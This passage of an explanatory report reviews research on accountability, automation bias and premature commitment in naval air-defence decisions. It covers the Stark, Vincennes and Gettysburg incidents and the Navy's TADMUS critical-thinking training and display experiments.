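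A third group learned only after seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, and they showed the same primacy effect as people who were not accountable at all. When they gave their verdict, they had as much reason to be careful as people told beforehand. Accountability therefore seems to have worked by changing how people took in the evidence, and it could not correct an impression they had already formed.

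Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, such as capital punishment. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after stating a position. Some expected to defend that position to another participant, whose views they knew in some cases but not in others. Raters scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many sides of the question a person considered and how well they connected those sides.

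| Person they expected to answer to | Complexity before taking a position | Complexity after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Taking a position simplified people's thinking when they expected to defend it, but not when they answered to nobody. Those who expected to defend their position concentrated on reasons why they were right. An identification operator who has announced "fighter" over the voice circuit is in a similar situation. Accountability may have made him more careful before the announcement, but it now gives him a reason to defend what he said.

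These scores measure complexity rather than accuracy, and questions about capital punishment have no answer an experimenter can check. The differences are also small on a seven-point scale.

Participants who knew their listener's views tended to shift their own towards them. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal, those who had written down their thoughts first averaged 5.49 when they expected a liberal listener, 4.37 when they expected a conservative one, and 4.80 when they expected no listener. Similarly, an operator who knows that his captain expects an attack might report one more readily. Accountable participants were also more nervous, so accountability could add to the stress that raises the need for closure.

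Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Before they form an opinion, people need to learn that they will be accountable for it, and they should not know the audience's views. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgement.

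A ship's crew meets the first condition, because everyone aboard knows that investigators will examine a mistaken shootdown. The last condition is harder to meet. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that political leaders routinely spend a good deal of time with pollsters. Officers have no pollsters, but they can infer what their superiors want from standing orders and from what happened to other captains.

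People in one organisation may also answer to different audiences. *Do the Right Thing* describes how advertising managers who have to justify themselves can favour the decision style their own colleagues respect, which makes agreement harder. If weapons officers admire quick decisions and intelligence officers admire thorough ones, accountability could make the two groups less likely to agree.

Extra effort also helps only if too little effort caused the error. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1989 experiment in which accountable people were more easily distracted by information that had little value as evidence. An officer who wants a complete justification might likewise give too much weight to an unanswered radio warning, because he can put it in a report.

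### Process and outcome accountability

People under process accountability have to justify how they made a decision, while those under outcome accountability answer for its results. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in 1996 by asking people to estimate probabilities. Some expected an interview about how they had made their estimates, and others could earn money for accurate ones. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that process accountability produced better-calibrated estimates. An officer's estimates are well calibrated if, for example, seven in ten of the contacts he rates as 70 per cent likely to be hostile turn out to be hostile.

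Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability causes enough stress to make thinking rigid, whereas people who answer for their process know they are safe if they use a defensible method. Outcome accountability also requires people to be right but gives them no guidance on how. If the stress explanation is correct, the threat of punishment for a bad outcome could hasten commitment by adding to the pressure on the crew.

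Process accountability can also make people less likely to put more resources into a decision that has gone badly, as Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in a 1992 experiment. Fox and Staw found the opposite effect with another kind of accountability in 1979. Decision-makers in their experiment were most likely to put more into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board.

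The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which participants made judgements from several cues. Process accountability gave better results than outcome accountability when each cue contributed separately to the answer, but not in more complex tasks where the meaning of one cue depended on the others. Many judgements of intent, such as whether a turn towards a ship is threatening, are of this second kind. Another study, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, reports the negative result stated in its title.

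Patil and colleagues also object to applying the laboratory results because most participants did not know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to prepare for any criticism. Organisations usually tell employees which procedure to follow, and employees can then satisfy an evaluator by following even a poor one. Aboard a ship, an operator could report checking a contact's altitude, as the checklist required, without comparing the figure with the previous one to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

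Patil and colleagues also point out that participants under process accountability often expected someone to ask respectfully about their thinking, while those under outcome accountability sometimes received only a bonus or nothing. Part of the difference may therefore come from how the experimenters treated people. Small changes in wording may also matter, such as asking participants to help someone understand a decision rather than demanding that they defend it.

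Outcome accountability has a different weakness in air defence, where mistaken engagements are rare and depend heavily on luck. A captain who fires on weak evidence may hit a real attacker and receive praise. Tetlock and Mellers still think some outcome accountability is useful, because procedures can turn into rituals and people who answer for results have a reason to notice when a procedure fails. They recommend testing mixtures of process and outcome accountability.

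A captain also has a stronger reason to check for more information when investigators judge him by all the information that was available, as in the Gettysburg case. Checking gives him little protection if they follow Fogarty and judge him only by the information he used.

### Accountability for following a machine

Automation bias can appear even when people know that a machine makes mistakes. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, such as tracking a target and watching gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

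The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The students still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces errors by people using an automated aid. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. This suggests that people can check a machine more carefully if they have a reason to. Other kinds of accountability might not help, since an operator who has to justify slow responses might check less.

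The result was weaker among professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulated cockpit and made some of them accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, since careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. Many pilots may also have felt accountable already, so the experimenters' instructions may have added little.

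Software can also reduce people's sense of responsibility. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that a computer display can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm their decisions cause. A supervisor may expect to share the blame with the software's designers if he accepts a wrong "hostile" label, but to take all of it if he rejects a correct one. That would give him a reason to accept the label early, even if he has doubts.

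No experiment described here tests that idea. Wilkins notes that accountability research has mostly studied people dealing with other people rather than with automation. The recent experiments by Kahn's group with cadets and by Rosbach's group with pathologists varied the adviser or the deadline, but not what participants would have to justify. Researchers could test the idea directly by telling some officers that they will be held accountable for following wrong labels and others that they will be held accountable for rejecting correct ones, then comparing how much evidence each group examines before deciding.

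### Accountability with a deadline

Kruglanski and Freund varied time pressure together with whether people expected to be evaluated, and predicted that a deadline would weaken the benefit of expecting evaluation. In later experiments, accountability offset the effects of tiredness and alcohol. But tired or drunk people can compensate by trying harder, which does not give a hurried crew more time.

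Suppose a crew has 60 seconds and each check takes 20. Accountability might lead the crew to make all three checks it has time for instead of one, or to start with the check most likely to disprove its hypothesis. But if officers spend 15 seconds recording their reasons or asking a superior to share the decision, they have time for only two checks. Accountability is therefore more useful under a deadline if it takes no time during the engagement. Automatic recordings of displays and voice circuits take no time from the crew, and neither do questions that officers know they will be asked afterward, such as what they checked before firing.

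### Punishments after the incidents

The treatment of officers after an incident can tell others which error their superiors punish.

| Incident | Error | What happened to those responsible |
|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Did not stop an attack | The captain and the tactical action officer received reprimands. The captain retired and the other officer resigned |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Shot down an airliner | Nobody received a punishment, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command |
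| Kabul, 2021 | Killed civilians in a drone strike | The Pentagon decided to punish nobody |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Shot down a friendly aircraft | The captain left in January 2025. The Navy has not specified other measures |

The Stark investigation recommended courts martial, but the Navy issued reprimands instead. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for one of the ship's air-defence officers. Admiral Crowe opposed it, and Defence Secretary Carlucci agreed with him.

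The consequences for Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, are less clear. Seck reports that the Navy "relieved" him, a word that can mean dismissal or an ordinary handover. According to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over* (2025), Navy officials said he was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances. He had commanded the ship since February 2023. By contrast, after the carrier Harry S. Truman was in a collision that injured nobody, U.S. Fleet Forces Command stated openly that the Navy had removed the carrier's captain because it had lost confidence in him.

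An officer who compares Stark with Vincennes could conclude that holding fire endangers a career more than firing does. This is an inference, and no study shows that officers drew that lesson. Fogarty reported that the thought of Stark influenced the captain of Vincennes, but the deaths of 37 sailors could explain this without any fear of a reprimand. The Navy also had other reasons to treat the two crews differently. It faulted Stark's officers for leaving their ship unprepared, whereas Fogarty found the Vincennes captain's conduct prudent. An officer who studied the Stark case carefully would learn to ready weapons and warn earlier, neither of which requires firing on weaker evidence.

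Some officers may also believe that shooting by mistake is better than failing to shoot at a real threat. Tetlock and Mellers describe this defence among analysts, who can argue that underestimating an enemy is much more harmful than overestimating him. The argument is sound if the two errors really differ that much in the harm they do, but it is an excuse if the officer decides how harmful each error is only afterwards.

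The Gettysburg case could teach the opposite lesson, that firing on a friendly aircraft brings severe criticism. But because the Navy has kept most of its measures secret, other officers cannot tell what it punished or why. Seck reports that aircrew were upset about what they saw as a lack of accountability. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, publicly accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk in the carrier's group. His statement draws attention to training and equipment as well as to the captain's decision.

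Police forces have tested accountability for the use of force more directly, by giving officers body cameras. In a trial in Rialto, California, that began in 2012, officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras as on shifts without them. In a larger trial in Washington, DC, which assigned cameras at random among more than 2,000 officers, the cameras had no detectable effect on their use of force. Neither result shows whether officers judged threats more accurately. A fall in the use of force could mean they made fewer mistakes or that they hesitated when someone was dangerous.

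### Delay when every option is bad

An officer who expects blame whatever he does may avoid deciding. Laurence Alison and his colleagues call it decision inertia when people keep deliberating between bad options without acting. In a 2015 study, they observed emergency commanders during a simulated plane crash over a city. Inertia was more likely when a decision had no time limit, involved several agencies and served a broad strategic goal. Neil Shortland, Alison and Joseph Moran describe similar delays in *Conflict* (2019), a book based on soldiers' accounts of wartime decisions in which every option seemed likely to do harm.

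Decision inertia is the opposite of premature commitment, and a deadline may help prevent it by raising the need for closure. A captain with a missile a minute away is probably less prone to inertia than a headquarters with hours to decide and several commands to consult.

Accountability can also make people keep things as they are. In a 1994 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people who had to justify a decision more strongly preferred the existing situation when a change would harm someone. Firing is such a change, so having to justify the decision should make a captain hold fire, though the punishments after Stark might have encouraged him to shoot.

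Gettysburg's firing on the two jets involved a delay of this kind as well as a hasty judgement. Seck reports that the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, did not do so for almost five minutes after the first word of the engagement. He may have feared leaving the ships open to a real missile, or he may not have understood what was happening. The ship launched both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have protected the second jet.

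## Training and displays against premature commitment: the US Navy's TADMUS programme

Accountability can motivate officers to check a threat hypothesis, but they also need to know how. After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme to find training methods and displays that would help crews judge contacts under pressure. Its researchers developed a course in critical thinking, a prototype display for a ship's senior officers, and exercises for whole teams.

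*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) traces the programme to a congressional investigation, which suggested that emotional stress may have contributed to the shootdown. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris also name the attack on USS Stark, so the researchers had reason to study crews that act too late as well as crews that fire by mistake. Two Navy research centres, in San Diego and Orlando, ran the programme jointly (Riffenburgh, *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study*, 1991).

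In early tests, the researchers put experienced officers through simulated encounters in crowded coastal waters. The officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, or mixed up whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first threat assessment throughout the scenario, whatever they learned later. A display that keeps the altitude in view can prevent some memory errors, but it will help less when an officer sees the altitude and explains it away. The critical-thinking course was mainly for officers who did this.

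### Building and testing a story

Cohen and colleagues based the course on nine real incidents in which naval officers had to decide whether to fire on a contact of unknown intent. They taught a method called STEP (story, test, evaluate, plan). An incident in which an unidentified aircraft circled near an American ship in the Gulf of Sidra illustrates the method.

The officer first builds a story around his current assessment, working out what must already have happened if it is true, what should be happening now and what should come next. The tactical action officer in the Gulf of Sidra, for example, thought the aircraft was attacking. He reasoned that Libya wanted to defend the waters it claimed, and that the pilot had taken off from a Libyan base, stayed low and turned straight towards the ship to strike before the crew was ready.

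A complete story also explains the attacker's motive and choice of target, which experienced officers ask about. If the story has gaps, the officer knows what to look for. In one practice scenario, an aircraft flies past an American command ship on its way to the trainee's own ship. The command ship is at least as valuable a target and easier to reach, so an attacker would need a reason to leave it alone. Instructors also have trainees build innocent stories. If an aircraft is on a rescue mission, for example, there should be something in the water to rescue, and the aircraft should be flying a suitable search pattern.

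Next, the officer tests the story against what he has observed. In the Gulf of Sidra, the circling and the lack of radar emissions were both evidence against an attack. Cohen and colleagues advise officers to look for an explanation before they drop an assessment. The tactical action officer's explanation, a broken radar, would account for both.

He then evaluates the assumptions the story needs. Cohen and colleagues compare explaining each contrary cue to stretching a spring. Eventually the spring snaps back, and the cues count against the story again. A pilot who meant to attack was unlikely to circle in plain view with a broken radar, so the captain built a second story around a friendly pilot and found its assumptions easier to believe.

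Finally, the officer plans for the possibility that he is wrong, as the captain did by readying weapons while he held fire.

Teaching people to repair a story may make them better at defending a wrong one. The evaluation step is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the officer's own sense of what is plausible. An officer who badly wants an answer may find the first story plausible enough and stop there.

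### The crystal ball exercise

To help officers find assumptions they have not noticed, the course uses an imaginary crystal ball that is never wrong. The officer chooses an important conclusion and imagines that the crystal ball shows it is false, although everything he has observed is true. He has to explain how that could be. The crystal ball then shows that his explanation is wrong too, and he has to find another, until he has a fair range of ways he could be mistaken.

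One class exercise uses the Iranian F-4 fighters that circled their airfield near the Strait of Hormuz in daylight. Most people would conclude that such aircraft are not attacking. When the instructor says the crystal ball shows that they are, trainees suggest that the pilots may be waiting for other aircraft, distracting the ship from another attack, or preparing to fire from a distance. The instructor then reverses the exercise by saying that the aircraft are harmless. Trainees suggest that the pilots may be testing their radar, signalling to the airfield because their radio has failed, or harassing the ship.

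A captain who believes either conclusion must also accept at least one of the explanations that go with it. He can check some of these explanations, for example by having the crew look for other aircraft if the fighters might be a diversion.

The exercise may also reduce overconfidence. Cohen and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which people became less overconfident when they had to look for reasons they might be wrong.

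The same reasoning can keep an officer from dropping a threat hypothesis too soon. The air-defence officer who watched a slow, silent aircraft approach from Iran asked himself how it could still be an attacker. The pilot might be searching for the ship by eye, but then he would not be flying in a straight line. He might have the ship's position from shore, but he was not heading directly for it. If he were searching by radar, the crew would have detected the signals. The only remaining possibility was that he meant to fire blind. The officer therefore had specific reasons for doubting an attack, and could have reconsidered if one of them no longer held.

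The exercise takes a few minutes, which a crew does not have when a low-flying aircraft is 45 miles away, so it fits best into planning or a long encounter. Cohen and colleagues say that after about half an hour of practice, trainees began to think of exceptions without the crystal ball. If this becomes a habit, it could help in shorter encounters too.

### The quick test

The course also teaches officers a quick test for deciding when to stop analysing. They continue only while the risk of waiting is acceptable, a mistake would be serious and the situation is unusual. They repeat the test as the situation develops, so that they stop when delay becomes too dangerous.

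Cohen and colleagues found that experience mattered a good deal in judging whether a situation was unusual. Less experienced officers knew the usual routes and speeds of airliners and patrols, and quickly noticed an aircraft that did not fit them. If it was also fast and heading for the ship, they tended to conclude that it was attacking. More experienced officers noticed that the aircraft did not fit an attack perfectly either, and recognised that the situation was ambiguous.

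The test's main weakness is that an officer who has already frozen on an answer may see nothing puzzling about the situation, and under the test he should then act.

### Two experiments with officers

Cohen and colleagues tested the course at two Navy schools. Study 1 compared 40 officers who had 90 minutes of training with 20 who instead took psychological tests, heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. In Study 2, 35 officers trained for four hours, partly on a simulator, in sessions spread over two weeks. This study had no control group, and only about half of the officers were in the Navy.

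Before and after the training, each officer played a tactical action officer in a simulated encounter. The researchers used two scenarios and varied which came first, so that an easier second scenario could not explain an improvement. They stopped each scenario three times. At each break, the officers judged a contact's intent, suggested alternatives, listed evidence against an assessment, tried to explain that evidence, and said what they would do next.

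| Measure | Study 1, untrained | Study 1, trained | Study 2, before | Study 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting items named per break | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Explanations of conflicting items per break | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Alternative assessments per break | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Officers with a contingency plan for firing | 6% | 13% | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| Agreement with the expert, in one scenario | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% |

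In Study 1, trained officers named significantly more conflicting evidence and made significantly more contingency plans, but the differences in explanations and alternatives could be due to chance. In Study 2, the first three measures improved significantly. The officers also relied less on a contact's speed, altitude, range and heading, which fell from 61 per cent of their arguments before training to 51 per cent after it.

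Trained officers did not become less confident. In Study 2, the gap in confidence between their first and second choices grew by 20 per cent, just short of statistical significance. In Mayseless and Kruglanski's experiments, by contrast, people who valued a quick answer were more confident after thinking of fewer possibilities. It is less clear whether the officers' extra confidence was justified, because their judgements improved in only one of the two scenarios.

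In the Study 1 scenario where judgements improved, an approaching contact might have been taking part in a rescue or using the rescue as cover for an attack. Untrained officers judged it hostile more often than trained officers did. Trained officers, like the expert, were more inclined to offer help, although the differences in action were not quite significant. A course that merely made officers slower to suspect an attack could have produced the same result. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that trained officers also recognise a real attack more often.

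### Problems with the measurements

The standard of accuracy was the opinion of one retired naval officer, who had also designed the scenarios. The contacts were invented, so there was no independent fact about their intent. Higher agreement therefore shows only that the trained officers' judgments were closer to his. He was experienced, so this may well be an improvement, but another expert might have judged some of the contacts differently. In each study, agreement rose in one scenario and did not change in the other. In Study 2, the rise was significant at only the first of the three breaks.

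The officers also answered while the scenario was paused, so the experiments did not measure how they would think with an aircraft still approaching. The extra thinking could help in a long encounter, but in a short one it could make officers miss their last chance to fire.

Cohen and colleagues wrote the questions to ask explicitly for contrary evidence and alternatives, so that untrained officers would know what to do. This makes the comparison fairer, but the questions then measure whether officers can find contrary evidence when asked, and officers who commit prematurely often do not look for it.

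The officers also could not query a contact, send a warning or change course during the scenarios. In Rudolph's study, many of the anaesthetists who failed had thought of plenty of diagnoses but had not tested them thoroughly. The naval experiments show that training led officers to name more alternatives, but they do not show that officers would test them.

Some of the reported figures are wrong. Cohen and colleagues measured disagreement among the officers with this formula, where p is the share who chose a given assessment:

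U = −Σ p log p

U is zero when everyone agrees and rises as opinions diverge. They report that it fell by 41 per cent in Study 2, from 0.31 to 0.22, but the fall is 29 per cent. They divided the difference by the later value instead of the earlier one. Their summary also gives the increase in contingency planning as 217 per cent, but a rise from 6 to 13 per cent is an increase of about 117 per cent. Neither error changes the main results. Greater agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because officers who have discussed the same examples in class may share the same mistakes.

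Study 2 had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the course from that of practice with the simulator and the questions. The most reliable finding is therefore the smaller effect in Study 1, where 90 minutes of training helped officers name about 50% more conflicting items than untrained officers did.

### The Army's version

The US Army adapted the course for staff officers who plan land battles and usually have more time to think. In one class, an officer was certain that an enemy would cross a river at a shallow, well-hidden point. The crystal ball exercise produced nine ways he might be wrong. For example, the enemy might notice the defenders moving there, or might not need to cross the river. The class then considered whether to dismiss each possibility, check it, change the plan or accept the risk. In a second part of the course, officers recalled events that had surprised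 them and the warning signs they had disregarded.

Cohen and colleagues tested this version in 1996 at two Army bases and analysed the answers of 29 trained officers at one and eight untrained officers at the other. The officers read about the invasion of an imaginary island and evaluated conclusions about it, first with some supporting information and then with new, mixed evidence. One conclusion was that the islanders would welcome American troops because they admired their elected governor. The officers then learned that a radical nationalist party had been drawing large crowds and that nobody had resisted the invaders.

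Trained officers gave more arguments than untrained ones (2.3 compared with 1.6 for each part of a problem), but this difference could be due to chance. A smaller share of their arguments was irrelevant (25 per cent compared with 39 per cent). Their overall judgements were significantly closer to the senior expert's on two of the eight problems. One of these was the problem about the islanders, where the expert had predicted that training would help most, which makes a chance result less likely.

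On one problem, untrained officers tended to keep their first view, and trained officers were more willing to revise it. On two others, untrained officers seemed to give up their first view too easily and trained officers kept it more often, though these differences were not significant. If the pattern is real, the course does more than encourage doubt, which alone could lead people to jump from one hypothesis to another.

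Eight untrained officers are too few for much confidence in any of this. They had also served longer on average than the trained officers, 13 years compared with 10, and may have differed in other ways because they came from another base. Two experts rated their agreement with each conclusion, and their ratings correlated at only 0.54. This low correlation adds to the doubt about the naval studies, which measured accuracy against a single expert.

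### A display of evidence for and against

A display can show contrary evidence to an officer who would not look for it. The TADMUS researchers designed a prototype for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996) reports that naval experts were extensively involved. The designers wanted to present the ship's existing data in a more useful form and to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

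Earlier research had found that officers mostly judged a situation by matching it to familiar patterns, and much less often by building a story to explain it. Most of the display therefore supports quick recognition. One panel plots a contact's altitude and range over time, alongside the ranges of both sides' weapons. An arrow shows whether the contact is climbing, descending or flying level. Another panel shows the planned responses and the period in which the crew should carry out each one.

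A panel called "basis for assessment" supports slower reasoning by listing the evidence for and against treating a contact as a threat, any missing information, and the assumptions the officer would have to accept. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, he may have to assume that it is carrying a weapon, and he could send a friendly aircraft to check. The panel therefore does part of STEP for him. But the system also produces its own threat assessment, so it has the same risks as any machine label, even though the officer can see the evidence behind it.

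Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version with eight experienced teams. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through the scenarios, as judged by five independent experts. The difference was gone by the end, when the important contacts may have become obvious. Teams using the prototype were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and spent less time exchanging basic data by voice.

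These results suggest that the display helps crews notice real threats sooner, which might have helped aboard Stark. The officers thought the evidence panel would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral contacts, but the reported results do not show that the display prevents such attacks, because they do not include how often teams wrongly judged a contact hostile.

They also used the panels with contact data, flight profiles and planned responses more than the evidence panel. Panels that were mostly text were harder to use, so an officer in a hurry may look at the altitude plot and ignore the list of contrary evidence. The researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so the benefit could have come entirely from the graphics that were quick to read.

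The scoring of defensive actions is another weak point. Morrison and colleagues used a form of the Navy's air-warfare team performance index. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999), Johnston, Paris and Smith wrote that getting adequate agreement between observers using such an index was a major challenge. They described a redesigned version with better training for raters.

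### Training the whole team

One officer's critical thinking helps little if his colleagues keep their doubts to themselves. Cohen and colleagues planned a team version of their course in which the leader regularly summarises the situation and mentions missing or conflicting evidence, which gives an operator who knows something relevant a reason to speak. Team members also take turns playing the crystal ball for one another.

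By 1999, about nine years into the programme, the Navy was preparing to test the training and the display together. The full TADMUS training would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so Johnston and colleagues chose the parts on decision-making and teamwork and left out stress management. Students spent two and a half hours on a computer course that drew on Cohen's work, then half an hour learning to recognise good and bad teamwork, including how people exchange information, support one another and take the initiative.

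Teams of six practised for a further two and a half hours. After each scenario, the team replayed it on the new display, paused at difficult moments and discussed what to do next time. In the Persian Gulf, for example, a crew might have to wait until an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, though by then it could already be close enough to fire. A team that has already planned for this has one less problem to solve under pressure.

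Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight teams that had both the training and the display with eight that had neither. This comparison could show whether the combination works, but not how much each part contributes. Five other teams had used the display without the training the year before, which might help separate the two effects. Johnston and colleagues had no results to report when they described the main experiment, which four teams had completed by then.

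### Later training and use at sea

The US Army's similar "Think Like a Commander" programme gives officers practice in analysing tactical situations. Shadrick and Lussier found in *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program* that it significantly improved their ability to pick out critical information quickly. Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz suggest in *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance* that deliberate practice of this kind may be more effective than general exercises. But picking out critical information quickly is a different skill from giving it enough weight when it contradicts a hypothesis.

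Fischer and colleagues came closer to that problem in 2009 with controlled studies of an online critical-thinking course for Army officers. According to a summary titled *validation of the model*, the course made officers more alert to likely errors and improved how they analysed information. Navy researchers also remained interested in teaching people to monitor their own thinking. In *Training Effectiveness Evaluation of Real-time Metacognitive Feedback* (2013), Milham, Pharmer and Fok studied feedback intended to teach this skill during a training scenario.

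The experiments by Cohen's groups provide little evidence on whether the gains last. In Study 1 and the Army study, officers took the final test on the day of the training, and in Study 2 they took it within the same two-week course. A skill that lasts a few hours or days might still fade long before an officer meets a suspicious aircraft at sea.

Some of the methods reached regular military training. The Army used the search for hidden assumptions in an experimental class at its staff college, where students estimated that their expertise had grown by 20 per cent. It then included this and related techniques in a required course. The Navy further developed its teamwork training for instructors aboard ships. McCarthy and colleagues describe a self-paced trainer based on the TADMUS research.

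No study appears to have shown that crews with this training make fewer mistaken engagements. Such errors are rare and ships differ in their equipment and missions, so comparing trained and untrained crews would be hard. After the Gettysburg shootdown in 2024, the Navy criticised a lack of "forceful backup", which is close to the supporting behaviour that TADMUS teams had practised in the 1990s. The crew may never have had such training, or it may have failed under pressure. The ship's IFF was also broken, which the crew could not have discovered through training in how to weigh evidence.
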